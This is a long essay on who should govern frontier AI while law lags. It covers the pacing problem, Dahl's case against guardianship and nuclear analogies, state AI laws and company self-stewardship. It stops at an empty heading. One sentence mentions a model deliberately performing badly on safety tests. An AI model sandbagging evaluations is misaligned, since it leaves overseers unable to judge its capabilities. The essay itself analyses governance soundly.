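# Guardians, stewards and leaders: who should govern AI when the law is too slow

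## Why law lags behind AI, and what guardians, stewards and leaders are

AI governance is the mix of laws, standards, company policies and informal pressures that shapes how people build and use artificial intelligence. Much of it concerns a few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable current models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In an ordinary industry, a legislature writes the rules, an agency enforces them and courts settle disputes. That process is hard to apply to AI because the leading models change within months, while a statute can take years to draft, pass and bring into force.

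Until the law catches up, somebody has to decide which models go on sale, who tests them first and how much risk is tolerable. For now, developers make most of these decisions, and governments step in occasionally. Some people would give a share of the authority to scientists, independent inspectors, citizens' assemblies or international organisations, and a few would hand some of the decisions to AI systems. "Steward" is a useful general name for whoever holds authority in this period. The word also has a stricter sense, and a steward in the general sense may fall well short of it.

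### The pacing problem

Legal scholars call the lag between technology and law the pacing problem. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, defined it in ASU News' *The work of keeping up with regulations on emerging technology never ends* (2018): "the speed of technology outpaces the speed of governance and regulation". His earlier *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and the Law* (2011) argues that technology is accelerating while law is, if anything, slowing down. Legislatures gridlock, courts move slowly, and regulation ossifies, meaning that agencies leave old rules in place because revising them is so laborious. As a result, some problems fall under rules that no longer fit them and others under no rules at all.

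Genetic testing is a good example. Within about two decades the cost of sequencing a human genome fell from over $100 million to under $1,000, nearly three times as fast as Moore's law (the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip), according to Technology Liberation Front (2018), a blog generally sceptical of technology regulation. Members of the US Congress first introduced a bill against genetic discrimination in 1995, but Congress did not pass the Genetic Information Nondiscrimination Act until 2008. The act covers health insurers and employers but not life insurers, so part of the problem remains in Marchant's second group.

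Speed is only part of the problem. Marchant also told ASU News that regulators have traditionally looked at safety and efficacy, whereas new technologies raise questions of privacy, autonomy and human enhancement that fall outside that remit. A faster agency with the same remit would still miss those questions. The Technology Liberation Front post argues that the gap between law and technology also widens partly because the public wants the new products, despite any unease people report about them.

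The European Union's AI Act fell behind the technology before it became law. The European Commission published its draft in April 2021 with no rules for general-purpose models, which can write, code and answer questions on almost anything. OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the European Parliament and the member states then had to settle a chapter on such models before they could agree on a text, which they did in December 2023. The Act applies in stages, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, some to December 2027 and others to August 2028, partly because the technical standards that companies would need were not ready. On that timetable, the last of those rules would apply more than seven years after the first draft.

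American states have acted faster but required less. California's governor vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed a less demanding successor, SB 53, exactly a year later. New York followed with the RAISE Act and Illinois with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act.

| Law | Became law | Duties begin |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force 1 August 2024 | First bans February 2025; general-purpose models August 2025; later stages follow |
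| California SB 53 | 29 September 2025 | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 6 July 2026 | 1 January 2027; audits from 1 January 2028 |

Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) by Levi, Ridgway and colleagues at the law firm Skadden. They see the three state laws as pieces of an emerging patchwork. Another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, considers them similar enough to amount to a national standard in practice, since developers will operate in all three states anyway (*Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

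### Eighteen months in Illinois

The Illinois audit requirement allows a rough calculation of how far AI can advance between the passing of a law and the date its requirements apply. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures this progress with a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method. METR pays professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity to attempt most of its tasks and records how long they take. It then runs the model six times on each task and fits a curve relating the model's chance of success to the human time. The horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. It doesn't measure how long the model itself works, and AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

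*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents METR's evidence that the abilities AI models bring to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. On METR's trend, time horizons, the length of task that models can manage, double every few months. Just under 18 months separate the governor's signature on 6 July 2026 from the start of the audit duty on 1 January 2028. If one doubling takes 3.6 months, that is time for about five doublings, a 32-fold increase. Models that could manage a task of one working day when the governor signed would then have successors that can manage one of about six working weeks when the auditors begin.

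The figure of 32 depends first on the assumed doubling time, and METR's estimates of the doubling time hold up fairly well. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the discussion forum LessWrong, ErnestScribbler (2026) allowed for failed human attempts and for uncertainty in the human times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A doubling time 10% longer or shorter would change the 32 to about 23 or 47. The horizons themselves are much less certain, since a plausible systematic error in the human times would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That matters less here, because an error that shifts every horizon by the same factor cancels out of the ratio.

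Multiplying task length by the same factor does not always raise difficulty by the same amount, though. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that thirty-minute tasks are hardly more difficult for AI than two-minute tasks. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Leading models passed that easier range some time ago, so another 32-fold increase would be a large step. It would also be hard to observe, as METR warns that figures above 16 hours on its standard task suite are unreliable.

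A more serious doubt is whether test tasks resemble work at all. METR's tasks are self-contained and have clear criteria for success, while most jobs are messier. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Ramez Naam compares benchmark projections with internal data from Google and OpenAI. In that data, models reach 80% reliability only on tasks of about nine minutes at Google and sixteen at OpenAI. Naam estimates that the projections overstate the length of real tasks models can complete by a factor of 41 for Google and 33 for OpenAI, and that the gap is growing.

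OpenAI's figures support a more cautious version of the Illinois calculation. According to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The October agents did better on the longer tasks than the March agents had done on tasks half as long, which implies that the task length they could manage at a fixed success rate more than doubled in seven months. Doubling every seven months gives roughly a sixfold increase over the Illinois delay. This rests on one company's estimates, and Naam finds slower growth at the stricter 80% success level than METR's trend would predict. Sixfold is a safer estimate than 32-fold for messy work inside a laboratory, and it still means that the first auditors will face rather different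 systems from the ones legislators considered.

Task length measures a model's capability, not its danger. A model with a horizon of six weeks may do little harm behind good safeguards, while a weaker one could give someone real help with a weapon. So the Illinois law will not be 32 times out of date in 2028, or even six times. The law can also adapt somewhat because, like the California law, it has developers publish their own safety practices, which they can rewrite in a week when a new model makes that necessary. But this also lets companies set much of the standard by which others will judge them.

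### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a reason to doubt that legislatures should simply hurry. While a technology is young, people can change it easily, but nobody yet knows which of its effects will matter. By the time the effects are clear, businesses, habits and infrastructure have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

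Collingridge's example was the motor car. In the first decade of the twentieth century, a British royal commission investigated cars and concluded that one of their worst problems was the dust they threw up from untarred roads. The commissioners were judging by what they could see at the time. Mass road deaths, exhaust fumes and suburbs that nobody could live in without a car came later, and by then a government that wanted fewer cars would have had to rebuild its towns.

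The Collingridge dilemma often appears alongside the pacing problem, as it does in Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), but the two call for different remedies. If law were merely slow, a quicker procedure would fix it. If Collingridge was right, a law passed quickly may address the wrong problem. He advised favouring decisions that people can easily correct, and watching for signs that they need correcting. A legislature that revisits a subject every few years is badly placed to do this. Much of the case for an interim steward is that a standing body could learn as the technology develops and change its decisions within weeks. The same freedom makes a steward hard to control, since nobody can write down in advance what it ought to decide.

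### Guardianship, stewardship and leadership

People who want such a body often use words like guardian, steward and leader interchangeably, but the roles differ in whose judgement decides and who can withdraw their authority.

Guardianship is rule by a qualified few whose judgement replaces that of the people they govern. In Plato's *Republic*, the classic version, philosophers govern the city after decades of training because they alone understand what is good for it. The other citizens cannot overrule them or vote them out. A guardian may be kind and may well be right, but because a guardian's right to rule rests on knowledge, disagreement from people who know less carries little weight and is not grounds for dismissal.

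Stewardship means holding power over something on behalf of others, with a duty to look after it and to answer for it. Pension trustees, for example, use their own judgement to choose investments without polling the pensioners, but they must serve the pensioners' purposes. They must also produce accounts, and a court can remove them if they abuse their position. Without these checks, they would be guardians of the pensioners' money rather than stewards, however honourably they behaved.

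In a leadership model, one actor sets the direction and others follow because of its example, persuasion or pressure, without any legal duty. Each follower keeps its own judgement and can stop following. The American state laws spread this way. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois modelled its act in significant part on those of California and New York. The Illinois legislators were not obliged to copy either state, and they added the audits where they wanted to go further.

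Leadership is formally the mildest of the arrangements, but followers can find it hard to leave. If Davis Wright Tremaine is right that three states have in effect set a national standard, then people in Ohio live under rules they had no part in making and cannot vote to repeal. An actor's role can also differ from one group to another. Rival companies can ignore the proposals that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, makes about the pace of AI development, so he is at most a leader to them. His relation to the public seems different, because the public cannot dismiss the head of a private company.

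For that reason the second question is usually more informative than the first. Most people accept that a surgeon or a central banker will use judgement they could not match, but in a tolerable arrangement they keep some way of ending that person's authority. The political theorist Robert Dahl distinguished between delegating authority, which people can later take back, and alienating it, which means giving it up for good. An interim steward for AI might begin with delegated authority that becomes alienated without anybody deciding that it should.

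### Whether to trust a steward

Management scholars have argued for decades about how far a company's owners should trust its managers, which is a smaller version of the same problem. Agency theory, the dominant view since the 1970s, assumes that managers pursue their own interests and know more about the business than the owners do. Under this theory, owners should therefore spend money on monitoring managers and tie their pay to results, so that their interests align with the owners'.

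James Davis, David Schoorman and Lex Donaldson set out a rival to agency theory in *Toward a Stewardship Theory of Management* (1997). They argued that some managers get more satisfaction from serving the organisation than from serving themselves. Supervising such people closely wastes money and may demotivate them, so owners do better to give them discretion. For instance, a board might let the chief executive also serve as its chair, an arrangement that agency theorists dislike.

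They did not claim that all managers are like this. Owner and manager each choose how to behave, and the outcome depends on both choices. Performance is best when both choose stewardship. If both choose the wary relation that agency theory describes, they at least limit potential losses. The mixed cases go badly, because an opportunistic manager exploits a trusting owner, and a loyal manager under heavy surveillance feels betrayed and may stop being loyal.

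Applied to AI, with the public in the owner's place, this is a reason not to treat every developer or regulator as a crook. It helps much less with the practical difficulty of telling a real steward from someone who only seems like one. Shareholders who misplace their trust can sell their shares and lose some money, but the public has no such way out, and a mistake about a powerful AI system may be irreversible. When misplaced trust can do so much more harm than misplaced suspicion, wariness looks like the better choice, even if it hurts the morale of honest stewards.

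In AI policy, stewardship has a softer meaning. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, adopted its AI principles in 2019 under the heading of "responsible stewardship of trustworthy AI". Under them, everyone with a stake in AI should seek good outcomes for people and the planet, and organisations should be accountable for how their systems work. The principles are soft law, meaning standards and pledges that no court enforces directly. They describe the duty of care adequately but don't specify who may dismiss a steward that neglects it, so they cover only half of stewardship in the stricter sense.

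### Accountability, and what to ask

The missing half is accountability, a word officials often use loosely. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, defines it narrowly as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, court or auditor. The actor has to explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. All of these elements are required. A company that publishes a long safety report is transparent, but under this definition it is not accountable if nobody can make it answer questions about the report.

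California's law meets some parts of the definition better than others. It requires developers to explain themselves by publishing their safety frameworks and reporting serious incidents, and it provides for consequences by letting the state's attorney general sue for penalties. It is weaker on questioning, because it sets up no standing body to which a developer must defend its framework while there is still time to change it.

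Anyone can use definitions like these to form a short set of questions for a proposed steward. The questions are easiest to understand when applied to a modest case, the auditors that Illinois will require from 2028.

The law has each developer hire its own independent auditor. Accountants who audit public companies work on similar terms, and both arrangements raise the same long-standing concern that a firm has a reason to be lenient if it wants its contract renewed.

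A steward that audits compliance compares what a company does with what it has promised and what the law requires. Whether the audit covers models still in training, or internal safety tests that went badly, depends on the access the developer grants and the state demands. A steward that sees only finished documents will not learn of a problem until the company chooses to write it down.

Auditors only report. Their findings may lead the state to act or embarrass the company into changing its plans, but auditors have no power of their own to halt a training run or a release. Much the same is true of most expert panels and advisory boards, even when a government presents them as oversight.

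It is harder to say who can remove a steward when the steward is more powerful. A company that hires an auditor can presumably hire another, and voters can remove a president, though slowly. It is much less clear who could remove the board of a private developer on the public's behalf, or an international body whose member states disagree.

An auditor's mandate comes up for renewal every year, so someone can regularly ask whether to continue it. The authority that developers now exercise over their own models has no renewal date, because no one formally granted it.

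## Rule by experts and Dahl's case against it

Nobody formally gave AI developers their authority, but an old argument in political philosophy implies that people who know enough do not need to be given it. Plato made this argument for guardianship, or rule by experts, in the *Republic* in the fourth century BC, and Confucius had taught something similar in China a century earlier. Lenin's doctrine that the Communist Party should lead because it understood the laws of history is a modern version. Dahl (1998), in *On Democracy*, describes guardianship as the major rival to democratic ideas throughout their history, and he spent a good part of his career trying to answer it.

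### The argument for guardians

Plato liked to compare governing with skilled work. Sick people go to a doctor rather than taking a vote among their neighbours, and passengers leave the steering to a pilot. In its modern form the argument runs roughly like this:

1. Some public decisions need knowledge that few people have.
2. A mistake in one of these decisions can be catastrophic.
3. Most people lack the knowledge and cannot acquire it in time.
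4. Therefore the people who have the knowledge should decide.

Guardians can sincerely believe that all people are of equal worth and claim only to know better how to serve their interests. They also need not think the public unusually foolish, since most adults regret some of their past choices and trust surgeons with their lives. Brutal governments have often used the argument for guardianship as an excuse, but Dahl (1985), in *Las armas nucleares*, did not think this refuted it, because democratic ideals have been misused in the same way.

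The conclusion follows from the premises only if we also assume that experts know what a policy should aim at as well as how to achieve it, that they will use their knowledge for the general good, and that knowing best gives a person the right to rule. Dahl concentrated on the experts' knowledge and motives. David Estlund, a philosopher at Brown University, later attacked the third assumption.

### Technical skill and moral judgement

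Dahl chose nuclear weapons as the subject of *Controlling Nuclear Weapons: Democracy versus Guardianship* (1985) because they seemed to offer the strongest case for guardianship. Few public matters are as complex, and none could kill as many people. He drew a lecture, *Las armas nucleares*, from the book and gave it that March at the Catholic University of Chile, during General Pinochet's dictatorship.

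Dahl began with questions that anyone who sets nuclear policy has to answer. Could a nuclear war ever be justified? May a state threaten one in order to prevent it? When, if ever, may it use the weapons, and against what? Would surrender at some point be better than fighting on? Physicists and generals know things that bear on all of these questions, but their training does not equip them to settle any of them. Even the choice of targets is partly a moral choice. In a 1962 war game run by the German defence ministry, the players aimed only at military targets, but the simulated attacks still killed 10 to 15 million people. A targeting officer can estimate that figure but has no special ability to judge what would justify so many deaths. Dahl suspected that the work might even dull people's moral sense, because those who do it every day have good reason to avoid thinking about such questions.

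A defender of guardianship could reply that the existing officials are the wrong guardians, and that a better school would teach ethics alongside strategy. Dahl doubted that such a school was possible. People become experts by narrowing their attention, and no single discipline combines moral understanding with technical knowledge across the whole of public policy. He suggested a test for anyone who claimed to have mastered such a discipline. They would propose policies in a dozen fields, specialists in each field would examine the proposals, and everyone else would judge how they did.

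Technical advice also rests on hunches about how the world works, and Dahl thought the nuclear planners' hunches were often poor. The United States fitted its missiles with several warheads, each with its own target. Critics predicted that the Soviet Union would do the same. It did, and arms control became harder. By 1985 the Pentagon was suggesting that both sides go back to single warheads. As late as 1982 the North American air defence command's warning centre had no reliable emergency power supply. The officer in charge of the "Football", the case containing the president's launch codes, from Lyndon Johnson's presidency to Jimmy Carter's later wrote that no president in that time could have opened it, because only aides knew the combination.

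These stories show that experts make elementary mistakes, but not that voters would have done better. In the case of the warheads, few voters would have known there was a decision to make. Dahl's argument about moral questions is stronger because it would apply even to planners who never made a technical error.

### Choosing between risks

Dahl thought research on decision-making had exposed a flaw in guardianship that Plato's earlier critics could not have seen. He borrowed an example from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, in which an unusual flu will kill 600 people unless the government acts. One programme will save 200 of them for certain. Another has a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. Each saves 200 lives on average, and most people choose the certain one. But when the same programmes are described by the number of deaths,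 so that the first means 400 people die for certain, most people choose the gamble. Sophisticated respondents switch as often as naive ones.

He then asked his audience to compare two nuclear strategies. The first gives a good chance of avoiding war indefinitely, but a war would kill nearly everyone in the country. The second makes war likelier, but a war would kill about a quarter of the population. Dahl gave no probabilities, but suppose the chance of war is 10% under the first strategy and 30% under the second. The expected deaths are then about 10% of the population under the first and 7.5% under the second. A planner who wants to minimise expected deaths should therefore prefer the second, while one who mainly wants to avoid war should prefer the first. If the chance of war under the second strategy rose above 40%, the first would also have the lower expected death toll.

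An expert might help establish whether 30% or 40% is closer to the truth, although Dahl stressed that such probabilities are usually little better than guesses. But expertise does not help anyone decide how much extra risk of war to accept in return for the country's survival if war comes. People who agree on every number can still disagree about that without either side having made a mistake that more training would correct.

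The flu experiment does not show that the public judges better than experts. If both are equally inconsistent, the result of a referendum on nuclear strategy could depend on how the question is worded. Dahl needed a separate reason for preferring the public's judgement to that of an elite, and he found it mainly in how power affects the people who hold it.

### Delegation and alienation

A patient who takes a doctor's advice has delegated part of a decision. She can ask for a second opinion, refuse the treatment or find another doctor. If she signed away the right to refuse, she would have alienated the decision, even if the same doctor kept giving her the same good advice. She would notice the difference only when she changed her mind. Dahl quotes with approval the adage that "experts should be kept on tap, not on top". Governing also differs from medicine because a patient chooses only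 for herself, while a government's decisions bind everyone, and it can imprison those who refuse.

Guardians in Plato's sense hold alienated authority, meaning that the people have given it up and, as Dahl put it in Santiago, their only recourse is revolution. He thought this dangerous because power tends to corrupt even able and well-meaning people, and because subordinates learn to tell powerful rulers what they want to hear. In his view, nobody had found a satisfactory way to recruit and train guardians and dismiss the bad ones. If guardians choose their own successors, they can come to favour relatives over talented people. If somebody else chooses them, the chooser needs the wisdom that the guardians were supposed to supply.

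Dahl favored democracy partly out of prudence. Imperfect democracies are a misfortune for their people, but imperfect authoritarian governments are far worse, so a cautious person would choose democracy even without expecting much of it. He also thought democracy was better at its best, because everyone takes part in making the laws and a people can learn from its mistakes. The point about learning is weak for nuclear weapons, because a country might not survive its first large mistake to apply the lesson. In such cases, Dahl's argument depends much more on his distrust of unchecked rulers than on his hopes for citizens.

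Dahl's *Democracy and Its Critics* (1989) presents guardianship in one chapter and criticizes it in the next. In an essay adapted from the same work for a 1986 conference in Santiago, Dahl based the case for democracy on two assumptions, that all people have equal intrinsic worth and that adults should have personal autonomy. A guardian can accept equal worth, so the case against guardianship rests mainly on autonomy. *On Democracy* treats autonomy as a presumption that each adult is the best judge of his or her own interests. A court can set this presumption aside for a particular person who cannot cope, after a proper hearing. Would-be guardians want it set aside for all adults, so the burden of proof falls on them rather than on the public.

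In his 1985 book, Dahl made a less familiar point that matters more for AI, which is that people can alienate authority without ever agreeing to. To delegate authority safely, people must know at least enough to understand the terms. In a passage reproduced by Foreign Policy In Focus, a website on international affairs, Dahl argued that when most people lack even that knowledge, they lose control while elections carry on as before. On nuclear weapons, he doubted that citizens could recapture "a control that in fact we have never had". In a review of the book, Schaefer (1986) took Dahl's objection to be that such an arrangement turns citizens into "political children" with decision-makers for parents. According to Schaefer, Dahl accepted that better-informed bodies must make some decisions for everyone else, and thought the main problem was the public's lack of information. Dahl's remedies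 included a panel of citizens chosen by lot.

### Control of the nuclear arsenal

Dahl had been worrying about this for more than thirty years. In November 1953 he edited a collection of essays on atomic energy, when the Baruch Plan for international control had failed and the US Atomic Energy Commission did much of its work in secret. *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (Michael Krepon, Arms Control Wonk, 2016) reprints parts of Dahl's essay. Dahl wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions that probably affected more lives than those of any old-fashioned authoritarian ruler. He allowed then that this might be "no more than a passing adjustment to a novel situation", but by 1985 he had stopped treating it as temporary.

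Later research largely supports Dahl on secrecy. According to Sterre van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025), American officials treated all information about building nuclear weapons as "born secret", even when it came from unclassified sources. Governments had good reasons for some of this secrecy, such as keeping bomb designs from other countries. But nobody could say how much was enough, so it spread to things that had little to do with bomb design. American officials denied accidents and understated what the arsenal cost. US nuclear documents take 57 years on average to become public, and by then the officials who wrote them have usually left office and many have died.

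Secrecy weakens the guardians' third premise, that most people lack the necessary knowledge. The public knew little about nuclear policy partly because the people who ran it kept information from them. That part of their ignorance was a result of guardianship, so it could not also justify guardianship.

Van Buuren also distinguishes the limits on democracy that come with nuclear weapons from those that governments chose. In every nuclear state for which information exists, the executive decides whether to launch, usually through one person checked by a few officials or officers. Elaine Scarry, a professor of English at Harvard, calls this a "thermonuclear monarchy". Its defenders argue that the decision must be fast, since a president may have only minutes between the detection of incoming missiles and their arrival. This argument applies only to immediate retaliation. In 1985 the United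 States estimated that it would have two or three days to decide whether to use nuclear weapons first against a Soviet attack on Europe, which is enough time to consult some members of Congress. India plans for a delayed response, so it has less need for a single fast decision-maker.

Even the wish for democratic control can push governments towards one-person rule. If only an elected leader may order a nuclear launch, and an attack on the capital might kill that leader, the leader must either decide before the missiles land or delegate the authority in advance to people nobody elected. Harvard Magazine's *Nuclear weapons are incompatible with the U.S. constitution and democracy* (2014) reports that Eisenhower considered using nuclear weapons twice, over Taiwan in 1954 and Berlin in 1959, and authorised certain commanders to launch if they could not reach him. British submarines carry sealed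 letters containing the prime minister's secret orders for use after an attack.

Elections give voters little control over whether nuclear weapons are used. A candidate who wants to deter an enemy must appear willing to use them, so voters cannot tell which candidates are bluffing. Congress does approve the arsenal's budget, and public opinion has at times constrained presidents, so American nuclear policy has never been pure guardianship. But approving the weapons is different from agreeing to a particular use of them, and citizens could not withdraw their consent after a launch. The decision would also affect people in other countries. In *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, van Buuren points out that if every American and every Russian voted on a nuclear war, about 6% of humanity would have had a say.

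No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, which is an impressive result for the guardians, but it is hard to establish how much credit they deserve. Van Buuren attributes part of the record to luck, citing false alarms that nearly started a war and accidents that people prevented by disobeying orders. To separate luck from skill, outsiders would need records that governments have not yet released. Van Buuren concludes that nuclear weapons can never be fully compatible with democracy, but that governments could make nuclear policy far more democratic.

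### Estlund's question and Brennan's answer

Dahl's argument is most open to attack where he doubts that anyone has superior moral knowledge. Estlund (2008), in *Democratic Authority*, thinks this doubt is too hard to defend, because if some political decisions are better than others, some people will probably be better at recognising them. Estlund also rejects the idea that democracy is valuable simply because it is fair. Flipping a coin between two candidates would be equally fair, but hardly anyone would accept it, which suggests that people want elections to draw on voters' intelligence.

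Estlund grants the guardians that political questions have better and worse answers and that a minority knows the answers best, but he denies that this gives the minority any authority. He asks them, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" and calls skipping that question the expert/boss fallacy. Doctors are experts too, but their right to operate comes from the patient's consent. Most people have never consented to their government, so its authority must have another basis, which Estlund thinks all reasonable points of view must be able to accept. Even if the pope knew God's will, he argues, that would not make it right to coerce atheists on the basis of Catholic doctrine.

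The best modern reply is *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011) by the philosopher Jason Brennan, who avoids claiming that experts have a right to rule. Suppose jurors ignore the evidence, follow a conspiracy theory, or convict a man because he is a Muslim. Brennan argues that nobody should enforce their verdict, even if it happens to be correct, and even if the same jurors have decided other cases well. He draws from this a competence principle: it is unjust to take away people's life, liberty or property, or seriously damage their prospects, through decisions made by incompetent or morally unreasonable people, or made in an incompetent or unreasonable way.

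Governments also impose momentous decisions by force, so Brennan applies the principle to officials, politicians and finally voters. He would restrict the vote to citizens who can show some competence, perhaps by passing an exam. He accepts Estlund's point against the guardians, that knowledge does not entitle anyone to rule, but argues that ignorance can disqualify a person from ruling.

This answers the charge of the expert/boss fallacy but does not meet Estlund's requirement that the terms of rule be acceptable to all reasonable points of view. Reasonable people will disagree about what belongs in the exam. A voter who cares most about civil liberties might object to losing the vote for a poor grasp of economics. Those who pass might also share biases that the exam does not detect, so a better-informed electorate could still make worse decisions. Brennan accepts that restricted voting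 would probably breach Estlund's requirement. He argues that it would be less unjust than letting incompetent people rule and would probably produce better decisions, though he admits that nobody knows this for certain.

In return, Estlund has since conceded in *Epistocratic Paternalism* that the prohibition on rule by the wise is probably not absolute, and neither is the one on making a person's private choices for them. Taking over may be justified if one person's competence is low enough and another would do enough better, which is part of why adults may govern children. So the two philosophers now disagree partly about the size of the gap in competence, which can be wide for one decision and almost nil for another.

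### How the argument fares for frontier AI

At least the technical decisions about frontier AI need rare knowledge, as the argument for guardians assumes. Few people can tell whether a safety test would catch a model that deliberately performed badly, and a legislator who guessed would be acting like Brennan's careless jurors. But the experts know less than the argument requires. Even METR does not fully trust its own measurements of the most capable models. The physicists of 1953 could calculate fairly well what a bomb would do to a city, but nobody can make a comparable calculation for next year's models.

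The possibility of catastrophe also applies to AI, although people disagree about how likely one is. Some mistakes would be permanent. A company that publishes the parameters of a model that can help make biological weapons cannot get them back. This risk does not clearly favour guardians, because a catastrophic mistake by an expert whom nobody could overrule would be as bad as one by an ignorant public. Dahl's advice to avoid the worst outcome would lead to several independent checks on any such decision.

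The third premise is right that most people lack the knowledge, but with AI, as with nuclear weapons, part of their ignorance comes from secrecy. Companies decide which test results and internal incidents to disclose beyond what the law requires. They have good reason to protect model parameters from thieves and to withhold instructions for making weapons. Other secrets protect them from competitors or embarrassment, and outsiders usually can't tell which secrets are justified. Disclosure would let independent specialists argue about the evidence in public, which is how most people come to trust any expert, though voters would still lack the specialists' technical knowledge.

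The shortage of time also supports rule by guardians less than it first appears to. AI moves too fast for a statute that takes two years to pass, but few decisions about it must be made in minutes. Companies plan large training runs and releases over weeks or months, so these decisions are much more like a nuclear first strike, which leaves time to consult, than like retaliation, which leaves little. But it makes sense to let an engineer on duty act alone to shut down a system that has begun to do damage, provided that somebody reviews the decision afterwards. A company that cites the speed of AI as its reason for deciding alone should have to show which decisions are that urgent.

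The argument's conclusion does not follow, because the largest decisions about AI are not technical. An AI researcher may be able to estimate how much a new model would speed up drug discovery and how much it would help somebody planning an attack. But choosing how much of that danger to accept for faster drug discovery is like choosing between nuclear strategies in Dahl's example, and so is choosing how many jobs a country should be willing to lose for faster growth. Most of the people who would bear the consequences do not work for an AI company, and many live in countries with no say over the companies' home governments.

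Developers also fail to meet a condition that Plato set for his guardians. He forbade them to own private property, so that they would have no interests apart from the city's. The founders and staff of the leading AI companies often own shares in them, and so have a financial interest in the models whose safety they judge. This doesn't mean that they judge dishonestly, but Plato thought the temptation too great even for people selected and trained over decades.

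Brennan's principle does not justify letting developers decide alone, because it applies to every momentous decision that one group forces on another, however well qualified the deciding group is. A laboratory with an excellent record would still wrong the people it endangered if it released a dangerous model after skimming the test results, just as a usually careful jury wrongs the one defendant whose trial it ignores. The principle supports letting competent outsiders block careless decisions, but not giving anyone the power to make all the decisions.

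Whether the public has delegated authority over AI or alienated it depends on whether people have the kinds of protection that patients have. A patient without a medical degree can check that her doctor has a licence, ask another doctor, look at the hospital's results and leave. A chatbot user can also leave, by switching to another company's chatbot. Someone whose bank account, job or life is at risk from a model that other people use cannot leave, and has to rely on an official or a court with the power to intervene.

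## AI companies as their own stewards

Officials and courts can step in only after they learn that something is wrong, and AI companies argue that they themselves will learn it first. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay, Amodei compared political institutions to Treebeard, the wise and very slow tree creature in *The Lord of the Rings*, who takes a whole day to say hello to another tree while an army cuts down his forest. In September he argued that companies should set standards together while legislatures work, because "passing laws can take time", as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

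Developers have advantages as stewards of AI. Their engineers often see what a model can do months before outsiders, and they can stop a training run the same day without a hearing or a vote. They also make many of the choices that determine how dangerous a model will be, such as which safeguards to build and how hard to test them. Amodei concludes that the risk of AI is not fixed and that careful builders can make it very small.

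In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024), Holden Karnofsky, who later joined Anthropic, defended the rough state of company safety policies. Mature industries such as nuclear power can draw on long research into what goes wrong. AI has no comparable research, and he thought it could take decades to get. He preferred companies to publish a rough policy, try it and revise it where it fails, much as they do with software. He suggested that critics should worry less about missing rigour than about how often companies revise their policies and whether they settle open questions.

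### The Race to the Top

Knowledge and speed might make a company a good steward of its own models, but they don't help it govern other companies' models. Amodei's answer is the "Race to the Top", the strategy on which he and his co-founders built Anthropic. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes it as showing by example that responsible practices are possible and "using market-like forces" to spread them. Rivals can copy safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, and its public risk analyses help outsiders judge the whole industry.

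Much of the pressure on rival companies comes from recruitment. When a candidate accepts a job because of some responsible practice at Anthropic, Amodei asks them to explain this to the companies they turned down. He writes that once a few candidates have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. He sometimes sees a similar effect with customers and journalists. This is a leadership model because rivals follow only out of self-interest.

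Amodei admits that although a company has more influence over its rivals when it is ahead, being ahead also speeds up the field. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws its rivals into two races, one towards better safety practices and one towards superintelligence. He thinks even Anthropic's practices fall far short of what superintelligence would require, so he does not think the better practices justify the faster race.

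The strategy had a quick success in September 2026. Amodei promised to admit embedded evaluators, who are outside assessors with ongoing, employee-level access, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same. By December Mowshowitz judged that neither company was giving evaluators the full access it had promised, partly because both had intellectual property to protect. Elon Musk, who runs the rival developer xAI, also backed Amodei, but Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he said research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead withhold new capabilities from the public.

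These responses probably differ because slowing down hurts a company's competitive position more than admitting evaluators does. Admitting evaluators is a nuisance, but it impresses recruits and gives competitors little advantage. A company that slows down gives its rivals a lead, so they can gain by ignoring its example. In his essays on pace, Amodei asks for coordination, and eventually for law, because example alone is least effective here.

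### Amodei's plan for pacing the frontier

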